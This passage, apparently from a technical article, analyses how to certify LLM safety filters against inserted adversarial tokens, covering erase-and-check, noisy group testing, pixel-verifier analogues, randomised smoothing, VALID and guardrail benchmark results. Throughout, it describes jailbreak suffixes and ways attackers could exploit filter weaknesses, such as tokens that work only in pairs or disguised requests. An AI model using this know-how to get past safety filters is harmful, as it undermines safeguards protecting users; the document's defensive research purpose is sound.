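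These calculations assume every innocent prompt has the same rate f, but a few will have a much higher one. If the average is 0.01%, up to 0.2% of innocent prompts could still have a rate of 5% or more. The threshold can't protect all of them from rejection, and a prompt whose rate is above the limit becomes more likely to be rejected as queries are added.

Some of these errors are unavoidable, as with "Tell me how the film festival ends", which can be an innocent question or an attack that inserts "festival". Suppose the filter flags exactly those versions that keep "how", "film" and "ends" but lose "festival". With b = 1/2, this happens in one query out of 16, so f = 1/16 for the innocent question. For the attack, the filter recognises a randomly shortened version of the original request one time in eight, so for d = 1 the bound is

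a = 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.

The two rates are equal because the texts are identical, so no threshold can separate them.

### Covering every attack more than once

A fixed list can tolerate wrong answers too. In an ordinary covering design, some possible sets of d inserted tokens lie inside only one erasure set, so a single miss can break the certificate. The defender can use a list in which every set of d positions lies inside at least m erasure sets, and require t harmful answers before flagging the prompt, where t ≤ m.

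1. For any attack within the limit, at least m queries erase all the inserted tokens.
2. If the filter misses at most m − t of these, at least t come back "harmful", and the procedure rejects the prompt.
3. On an innocent prompt, the procedure stays below the threshold as long as there are at most t − 1 false alarms.

The two tolerances add up to m − 1. With m = 3, for example, the procedure tolerates one miss and one false alarm if t = 2, or two misses and no false alarms if t = 1.

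Three copies of the 166-query design use 498 queries and cover every set of three positions at least three times. The defender has to number the tokens differently in each copy, because repeating the same erasure sets would repeat a deterministic filter's mistakes. If two copies share an erasure set that matters, the defender can renumber one of them again. The list can't be much shorter, since the staged counting argument for covering designs, applied to triple coverage, gives a minimum of 445 queries when each erases 20 tokens.

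The defender still has to know how many misses to expect. Misses in the three copies may have a common cause, such as all three queries erasing an indispensable word along with the inserted tokens. An attacker who knows the list can look for a place to insert the tokens where this happens.

If the filter is deterministic and d is small, though, the defender can find every such weakness in advance. After a query erases all the inserted tokens, the remaining text depends only on the original prompt, the attacker's chosen positions and the erasure set, not on which tokens the attacker inserted. The 166-query design has 166 × 1,140 = 189,240 combinations of an erasure set and three inserted positions inside it. At three milliseconds per text, the defender can run the filter on all the resulting texts in about nine and a half minutes, then repeat the much smaller check for one and two inserted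 tokens.

If the filter flags at least one text for every possible placement, that harmful prompt is certified under a rule that requires one harmful answer. The triple design takes about 28 minutes per harmful prompt, and the defender can check whether every placement produces at least two harmful answers. This is much less work than testing the filter's full deletion tolerance, which would include trillions of deletions that are not on the list. The filter may also fail on some deletions without the prompt losing its certificate. But the calculation is feasible only for small d. With six inserted tokens, a prompt of 100 has 1.19 billion placements, and testing even one text for each would take 41 days.

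On innocent prompts, the benefit of requiring two harmful answers depends on how the filter's errors cluster. With 498 queries and f = 0.01%, independent errors would produce two or more false alarms about 0.12% of the time. Without assuming independence, the chance of at least t false alarms is at most fT/t, which is 2.5% here. That limit is higher than the 1.7% for a single copy that requires one harmful answer. The extra coverage could therefore increase false alarms if the filter tends to misjudge several shortened versions of the same prompt at once.

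### Sending suspicious texts to a second filter

The first filter can be allowed more false alarms if flagging an input doesn't lead directly to a refusal. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* protect its Claude models in two stages. The first classifier screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a second, which is more accurate but needs more computation. Anthropic adopted this arrangement after testing a classifier that read both sides of the conversation. That classifier cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but it increased computing costs by 50%.

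The same idea could work with erasures. If a filter that uses little compute wrongly flags 1% of shortened innocent texts, and a second filter wrongly confirms 1% of those, the combined false-alarm rate is one in 10,000. An innocent prompt with 132 queries would need the second filter only 1.3 times on average.

The certificate holds only if the second filter reads the shortened text that the first one flagged. If it reads the full received prompt, its input includes the inserted tokens, which the attacker may have chosen to fool this filter too. The second filter must also recognise damaged requests. If the first flags 80% of half-erased versions and the second confirms 90% of those, p(1/2) falls to 0.72 and the search for d = 3 needs 147 queries instead of 132.

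Two filters may also make the same mistakes, and then the second removes few false alarms. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018) describes a similar difficulty with human judges, where several non-experts may give the same wrong answer because they all relied on the first result of the same web search. The paper notes that researchers often assume independent answers to make the analysis tractable, even though this is unrealistic. A defender should therefore measure how often both filters flag the same innocent text instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

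### Locating tokens from unreliable answers

Once the filter has labeled a text harmful, that text can serve as a base, and finding the inserted tokens becomes ordinary group testing with "safe" as the positive result. Filter errors have different consequences at this stage. If the filter labels a harmful text "safe" when it contains no inserted tokens, that is a false positive, and tokens from the original prompt may be mistaken for inserted ones. If it labels a text "harmful" when an inserted token is still present, that is a false negative, and the inserted token is wrongly ruled out.

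The adaptive search described earlier takes up to 21 queries to find three inserted tokens among 50. If each answer is wrong independently 10% of the time, a 21-query search gets every answer right only 11% of the time. Reducing the chance of any error to 1% takes 15 repeats of each query under the repetition bound, or 315 queries in total. The bound is somewhat cautious, and an exact calculation shows that 11 repeats, or 231 queries, are enough.

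Repeating every test is wasteful. *Group Testing with General Correlation Using Hypergraphs* (2024) describes a method that updates the probability of each possible answer after every test and repeats tests only at some steps. Aldridge and colleagues describe a scheme that first finds most of the defectives with noisy pools, then corrects the mistakes by testing each suspect individually on the order of log k times.

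Their survey also gives the number of tests needed under several models of random error. The table applies when the number of defectives k stays fixed as the number of items n grows. The first entry gives the leading term exactly, and the others omit constant factors.

| Error model | Meaning in the search for inserted tokens | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Any answer is wrong with probability ρ | k log₂ n / (1 − h(ρ)) |
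| Addition | The filter misses clean text with probability φ | k log n / (1 − φ) |
| Dilution | Each inserted token fails to hide the harm with probability ϑ | k log n / (1 − ϑ)² |

Here h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) measures how much information the errors destroy. A 1% error rate raises the number of tests by about 9%, and an 11% error rate doubles it. The survey's dilution model describes weak inserted tokens quite well. If each one fails 20% of the time, the test misses a text with two of them only 4% of the time. But the model assumes these failures are independent, and an attacker may choose tokens that always fail alone and always succeed together.

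All three models also assume that only the defectives in a pool affect the result. That assumption fails if adding or removing clean words changes the verdict. Aldridge and colleagues cite examples by Teddy Furon in which the number of tests cannot stay proportional to the counting bound because this assumption fails.

Decoding also has to tolerate wrong answers. The COMP rule clears an item after one negative test, so one wrong answer can clear an inserted token. Noisy COMP instead uses the share of an item's tests that were positive, and calls the item defective if that share is close to what the known error rate would produce. Ganesan and colleagues adapt this rule to inhibitors, which act as random noise when the tester is looking for defectives. However, their rule for identifying inhibitors still requires that an inhibitor never appear in a positive pool. That rule would fail if the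 filter flagged one text containing "teapot", so a defender would need a threshold there too.

Methods that repeat the same test lose their guarantee if errors persist across repeats, but methods that use many different random pools can keep it if errors in different pools are unrelated. *Nonadaptive Noise-Resilient Group Testing with Order-Optimal Tests and Fast-and-Reliable Decoding* (2023) repeats a whole design with the items reshuffled each time, then takes the majority result for each item. If each copy misclassifies a given item with probability ε, the majority of σ copies does so with probability at most ½(4ε)^(σ/2). Five copies reduce a 1% error probability to at most 0.016%.

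Reshuffling can also help with errors caused by particular words, as long as the word doesn't cause the error in every pool that contains it. In "Do not hold back, tell me how the film ends teapot", the adaptive search wrongly identified "not" as an inhibitor because its base lacked "hold back". Random pools sometimes contain both "not" and "hold back", and the filter flags those texts if "teapot" is absent. A full inhibitor never appears in a flagged text, so the defender can tell that "not" isn't one.

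*Group-based Query Learning for rapid diagnosis in time-critical situations* (2009) handles persistent errors differently, by grouping all the answer patterns that one object could produce with a limited number of errors and then searching for the right group. This works only if no two objects can produce the same pattern within that limit.

The same principle yields an error-tolerant design for tokens. Suppose the query answered "harmful" erased 49 tokens, up to three of them inserted. The defender divides these tokens into seven pools, using the construction behind the 44-pool design, and repeats this for seven rounds instead of four. Two tokens share a pool at most once, so the three inserted tokens can spoil at most three of a clean token's seven queries. At least four of a clean token's queries should therefore come back "harmful", while none of an inserted token's should. If at most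 u "harmful" answers are misleading, the defender clears only the tokens with more than u "harmful" answers. This succeeds as long as u plus the number of misses is at most three. It takes 49 queries, compared with 28 for the version without error tolerance.

An attacker can cause far more errors than that. If inserted tokens work only in pairs, the filter labels every pool with just one of them "harmful", and all seven queries for a token may be misleading. Results for random errors offer no protection here. *Non-adaptive Group Testing* (2012) notes that its guarantees cover most patterns with a given share of errors, but not all of them, as a worst-case guarantee must.

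Cheraghchi (2008), in *Noise-Resilient Group Testing*, proves a limit on how many errors any worst-case scheme can withstand. Start with no inserted tokens and add them one at a time until there are d. With correct answers, each addition can only change results from "harmful" to "safe". Each step must change more than e results, or else e errors could hide it. There are d steps, and only T results to change, so

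d(e + 1) ≤ T.

A scheme that finds the exact set can therefore tolerate errors in at most about 1/d of its tests, even if it chooses the tests adaptively. With 49 tests and three inserted tokens, the limit is 15 errors, and it may not be achievable.

Accepting an approximate answer helps only with false positives. Cheraghchi shows that on the order of d log n tests can produce a list that contains every defective and at most on the order of d good items. This works even if an adversary creates false positives in any fixed share of the tests below 100%, but false negatives can affect only a share of about 1/d. For prompts, the design could tolerate a filter that often fails to flag harmful text with no inserted tokens, but it could tolerate few "harmful" answers on text that still contains them, which are the errors the attacker controls.

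If the attacker stays within that limit, the short list is almost as useful as an exact one, because the defender can erase every token on it and run the filter on the rest. If the attacker inserted three tokens and the list has six, this removes only three clean tokens.

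## How does this compare with other ways to certify robustness?

Covering designs, the lists of blocks that contain every possible set of attacked positions, have already made one exhaustive search practical, though for images rather than text. An attacker who changes a few pixels in an image can make a neural network mislabel it. To prove that no such attack exists, a verifier has to rule out every choice of pixels and every value the attacker could give them. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. The best current tool usually completes the proof within a few minutes.

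### Proving that a few pixels don't matter

The verifier takes a block of pixels, lets each one have any value from black to white, and calculates limits on the network's output, instead of running the network on one altered image at a time.

Suppose a network labels an image "7" with a lead of 10 points over the next label, and the verifier calculates that no pixel in a block of 12 can reduce the lead by more than 0.8. All 12 together can then reduce it by at most 9.6, so the label stays "7" whatever the attacker does to them. The same proof covers every smaller set of pixels in the block, because the verifier allowed for the other pixels keeping their original values. For example, it covers all 792 sets of five pixels, which would otherwise need separate proofs.

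Real networks are not simple sums, so the verifier calculates upper and lower limits for each layer's output. The true output always lies within these limits, but they are loose and get looser as the block grows, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, combines these block proofs with covering designs. Shapira and colleagues describe how it works, here for five pixels:

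1. Choose a covering design, so that every set of five pixels lies inside at least one block.
2. Try to prove each block with a fast approximate verifier.
3. If a block fails, split it with a smaller covering design and try the smaller blocks.
4. If a block of only five pixels fails, run a slow exact solver, which either proves the label or finds an attack.

Using larger blocks reduces the number of proofs needed, but each proof is more likely to fail. Calzone tries 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels, records how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes, and calculates which sequence of block sizes should finish soonest. Even so, it often failed to finish five-pixel problems within five hours.

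CoVerD (Shapira et al., 2024) uses better designs. The smallest known coverings come from finite geometry, but they exist only for certain numbers of points. CoVerD takes one with more points than the image has pixels and deletes the extra points from every block, much as the 166-query design for 100 tokens came from a space of 125 points. This leaves blocks of different sizes, which is fine if the verifier can check blocks of any size. These designs had 8% fewer blocks than the Schönheim bound for four pixels and 15% fewer for five, which is possible because the bound assumes equal block sizes. On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

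*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) improved the block proofs. If the attacker can change only five pixels in a block, the verifier only needs to add up the five largest effects. With the limit of 0.8 points per pixel, five pixels can reduce the lead by at most 4 points, so even a block of 50 could pass. On the hardest test cases, this made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast.

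FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues released in 2026, adds another way to split a problem. It can start by trying to prove that no change to any five pixels in the whole image will succeed as an attack. If that proof fails, it creates 784 easier problems, one for each pixel, in which that pixel is among those changed. A proof for pixel 1 rules out every attack that includes pixel 1. Where a proof fails, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel, and so on. It can also create problems in which at least two of the changed pixels lie in a certain block, and split that block with a covering design if the proof fails. Before it starts, it samples problems of each kind and picks the plan with the shortest predicted time.

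The table combines results for all the tested networks, with a 30-minute limit for most images. The earlier tool is CoVerD with the improved block proofs.

| Pixels changed | Possible sets, 28 by 28 image | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by the best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 16 billion | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 320 trillion | 56.8% | 20.3% |

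At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the earlier tool. On convolutional networks, the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%. Successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, using a server with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Some of the improvement comes from processing many blocks at once, which the earlier tool can't do.

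These percentages leave out images for which a separate search had already found an attack. In the five-pixel tests, the networks labelled 1,058 of 1,100 images correctly. The search found attacks on 318 of those, FocusBranch proved 641 safe, and 99 remained unproved. FocusBranch therefore certified about 61% of the correctly labelled images.

### What a text verifier would have to bound

A query to a safety filter gives a verdict on one text. If the defender erases a block of 20 tokens from a 100-token prompt, the query shows how the filter judges the remaining 80. If the attacker inserted only three of the erased tokens, the original prompt also contained the other 17, and the query doesn't show how the filter would judge that prompt. The pixel verifier covers the equivalent case by calculation, while the fixed designs for text have to assume deletion tolerance, meaning that the filter's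 verdict on the original prompt would stay the same without those 17 tokens.

A verifier for text could remove that assumption by bounding the filter's harmful score over many erasures at once. The following derivation uses the 166-block design for 100 tokens and d = 3:

1. Give each of the 20 tokens in a block a switch that keeps or erases it.
2. Prove that the harmful score stays below the filter's threshold for every setting that erases at most three of them. One such proof covers 1,351 versions of the prompt.
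3. Repeat this for all 166 blocks. Every set of up to three tokens lies inside some block, so the proofs together show that the filter would label all 166,751 versions safe.

The defender could then pass the prompt with the full certificate of erase-and-check, without assuming anything about missing words. If the proof failed for a block, the defender could query that block's 1,351 versions one by one. With failures in 17 of the 166 blocks, that would take about 23,000 queries, a seventh as many as the exhaustive search. Even if every proof succeeded, the proofs would save time only if each took less time than about 1,000 ordinary queries, or three seconds at the speed estimated for DistilBERT.

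Nobody appears to have built such a verifier for a safety filter. Deng and colleagues leave language models to future work because of the models' size and non-linearity. The networks in the FocusBranch tests had between 384 and about 35,000 neurons, and the largest was tested only against three-pixel attacks. Language models also multiply the effects of different tokens together, which tends to make the calculated limits looser.

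Erasing a token moves all the later ones forward, and a language model takes position into account. Images don't have this difficulty, because a pixel stays in place when its neighbour changes. Cheng and colleagues avoid the shift by hiding tokens from the model without changing the others' positions. This suits attacks that replace words. But if an attacker inserts tokens, hiding them would leave gaps in the position numbers, so the filter wouldn't receive exactly the original prompt. A verifier would have to bound the effect of the shifts, or the defender would have to measure the filter's accuracy on prompts with such gaps.

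The defender could instead try to prove that the filter, used alone, resists every insertion into a given harmful prompt. This is closer to what the image verifiers do. They do all their work in advance, so the network still runs only once per image in use, whereas erase-and-check repeats its search for every prompt. But a proof can succeed only if the filter resists insertions, and the DistilBERT filter did not. The erasure verifier has an easier task because it only has to prove that the filter still classifies an innocent prompt as harmless when a few words are missing.

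### Taking a vote over random versions

Randomised smoothing is the most widely used way to certify large networks, because it treats the network as a black box. The defender makes many random variations of the input, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. The certificate is possible because an attacker can shift the vote by only a limited amount.

Suppose an attacker controls r of the N tokens in a text, and each variation keeps k tokens at random. A variation contains none of the attacker's tokens with probability

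ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

In the worst case the attacker decides the verdict on all the other variations, so the correct label's share of the vote falls by at most 1 − ρ. If that share was p before the attack, the majority is safe when

p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2.

Requiring a majority makes this condition strict. Even a filter that is never wrong on clean variations (p = 1) can keep at most 20 of 100 tokens if the attacker controls three of them, and at most three if the attacker controls 20. The random search for inserted tokens can keep about half the prompt against a three-token attack, because it needs only one harmful verdict to reject the prompt.

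However, smoothing can also certify that an attacker can't make a safe text look harmful, which erase-and-check doesn't attempt. It covers replaced words as well as inserted ones.

Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches on suffix attacks. Their smoothing procedure checks the same shortened versions as erase-and-check but rejects the prompt only if the filter flags most of them. If the filter flags s of the versions made from the clean prompt, the longest suffix that smoothing could possibly certify has

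min(s − 1, d/2)

tokens, with d/2 rounded down. The d/2 arises because every version that erases only part of the suffix may come back "safe", and those versions must not form a majority. With d = 20, smoothing can therefore certify at most ten tokens, while erase-and-check certifies all 20.

The other term, s, can limit smoothing more. If a filter flags "Tell me how the film ends" but not "Tell me how the film" or anything shorter, then s = 1, and smoothing can't certify the request against even one added token. On a sample of 50 AdvBench prompts, erase-and-check certified a clearly larger share than smoothing could at best, except for very short suffixes.

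Cheng and colleagues apply smoothing to jailbreaks, using 100,000 random variations to calculate their certificates. They report that a version which keeps 70% of the tokens is safe against changes to 14.6 tokens on average when tested with GCG suffixes. This can't be a valid guarantee, because a single changed token appears in 70% of the variations, so an attacker who controls it may control 70% of the vote. The theorem mistakenly requires the winning label to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives 2(1 − ρ). For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, when the largest possible lead is 1.

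The experimental results don't depend on the theorem. GCG attacks succeeded 84.2% of the time against an undefended Llama 3 and 1.2% of the time against the defended version. The defence reduced accuracy on harmless tasks from 96.5% to 94.1% and raised the time per prompt from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the results. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) certifies this defence under the assumption that once at least k characters of an adversarial suffix have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. The defender estimates ε by testing known attacks. The guarantee therefore covers future attacks only if they are at least as fragile as those tested, and an attacker who knows this can search for a suffix that better withstands character changes.

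*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies language models against replaced words. A language model first ranks the words of a text by importance and drops the least informative ones. The method then makes 1,000 variations by swapping random words for synonyms, keeps the largest group with similar meanings, and takes a vote among them. The table shows the average number of words that can be replaced with the label provably staying the same, at 95% confidence, with GPT-3.5 as the model. RanMASK, an earlier method, hides random words instead of replacing them.

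| Task | RanMASK | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1.24 words | 1.58 words |
| News topics | 2.78 words | 3.51 words |
| School mathematics problems | 0.80 words | 1.16 words |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as a method that asks a language model to fill in the hidden words. Its thousand variations per text are far fewer than 166,751 queries, but its certificates are small and don't cover inserted tokens. They also apply to the shortened text, so they don't cover attacks that change which words the first step keeps. The proof that grouping helps assumes that grouping raises the correct label's share of the vote. This is plausible for ordinary text, but an attacker might try to prevent it.

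### Certifying the answer instead of the prompt

All these methods assume a limit on how much of the prompt the attacker can change. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit by certifying what the model writes. Its method, VALID, keeps a specialised chatbot on its subject, such as medicine, and the guarantee holds for every possible prompt.

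In VALID, the main model reads the prompt and proposes an answer. Without seeing the prompt, a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject calculates how likely that answer is. If the main model finds the answer much more likely than the guide does, the system rejects it and tries again, up to R times, before refusing to respond.

Let G(y) be the guide's probability for an answer y of m tokens, and let c be the largest ratio between the two models that the system allows per token. For any prompt, the probability that the system gives the answer y is at most

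R × c^m × G(y).

The proof starts with a single try. The system either rejects y, so the probability of outputting y is zero, or accepts it because the main model gives y a probability of at most c^m × G(y). Further tries multiply this limit by at most R. The attacker can influence the main model but not G(y), because the guide never reads the prompt.

For example, suppose c = 10 and the guide gives each token of a ten-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 1%. Then G(y) is 10⁻²⁰, and no prompt can make the system give that exact answer with probability above 10⁻¹⁰ in one try. A medical answer whose tokens each have a probability of 20% under the guide always passes, since the ratio can't exceed five per token.

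Emde and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 as the main model and a guide trained on medical questions and answers. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge. Limiting every off-topic answer in a test collection to a probability of 10⁻⁵ lowered the score to 66.7%, and a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ lowered it to 47.7%. They estimate that a service with ten requests per second would need a limit of around 10⁻⁹ to keep off-topic answers from such a collection to about one a year. The guide adds little computation because it is far smaller than the main model and reads each proposed answer once.

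The limit applies to each answer separately, and an off-topic answer can be worded in so many ways that the probabilities could add up to much more than 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues say the total is impractical to calculate, so they check a finite set of examples. The guide also doesn't measure whether an answer suits the question. It gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about tax returns, where that is a good answer, or showers, where it is a bad one.

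VALID is therefore a poor substitute for a safety filter when the harmful answers are on topic. It could keep a film website's chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it probably couldn't stop the chatbot from revealing a film's ending, because that is also on topic.

### The accuracy of current filters

No verifier can certify a correct label that the network doesn't give. In the FocusBranch tests, the two clothing-image networks labelled 83 and 86 of 100 images correctly, which capped the number of useful certificates. Filter-based certificates for text have the same kind of limit. Llama 2 recognised 92% of AdvBench prompts as harmful, for example, and a faster search can't raise that share.

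Relying on deletion tolerance can only lower this ceiling. Random erasure could in principle certify a request even if the filter misses the complete version, as long as the filter flags enough of the shortened ones. That would be odd behavior for a filter and is unlikely to happen often.

A defender needs newer filters' detection rates on plain harmful requests to estimate the ceiling for those filters. Published evaluations often mix such requests with attack prompts, on which a filter may do much worse. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available filters from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others. For each kind of prompt, the table gives the share of harmful prompts that the filters let through, pooled across all ten.

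| Kind of prompt | Source | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | JailbreakBench, by category of harm | 7.8% to 24.4% |
| Attack prompts | Jailbreaks collected online | 45.9% |
| Attack prompts | Collection of known jailbreak techniques | 45.0% |
| Attack prompts | Requests presented as research | 73.8% |
| Attack prompts | Requests presented as company business | 87.3% |

Only the first row is relevant to the ceiling. If a filter matched this group's average, erase-and-check could certify at most about 92% of plain requests in the easiest category and 76% in the hardest. Individual filters will differ, and the combined figures don't show by how much.

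The other rows show how the filters perform against attacks when nothing is erased. Many of these attack prompts contain no inserted tokens to remove. In one of Young's examples, someone claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into the company's supplier database. Erase-and-check's certificate doesn't cover this kind of disguise.

Young also compared results on public test collections with results on 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The public set includes harmless conversations and jailbreaks, so the 91.0% doesn't measure detection of plain harmful requests alone. The new prompts are also harder because most are disguised requests. Young still suspects that some filters had seen the public prompts in training, though the data can't prove it.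 If so, a certified rate measured on a public collection would be too high for requests the filter has never seen, and a defender should measure it on unpublished ones.

A filter that flags more harmful prompts often raises more false alarms. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a recent filter, AprielGuard, caught 96% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of attack prompts, but also flagged 31% of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 97%, but only because the test had roughly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. Most services receive far more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

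False alarms matter even more when the defender runs the filter many times per prompt. Qwen3Guard classified 91.2% of Young's complete harmless prompts correctly. If its 8.8% error rate were the same on shortened prompts, it would be just under the 10% limit derived earlier for a random search with d = 3 and p(1/2) = 0.8. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B classified 97.3% of the harmless prompts correctly but flagged only 21.8% of the harmful ones, counting both plain requests and attacks.
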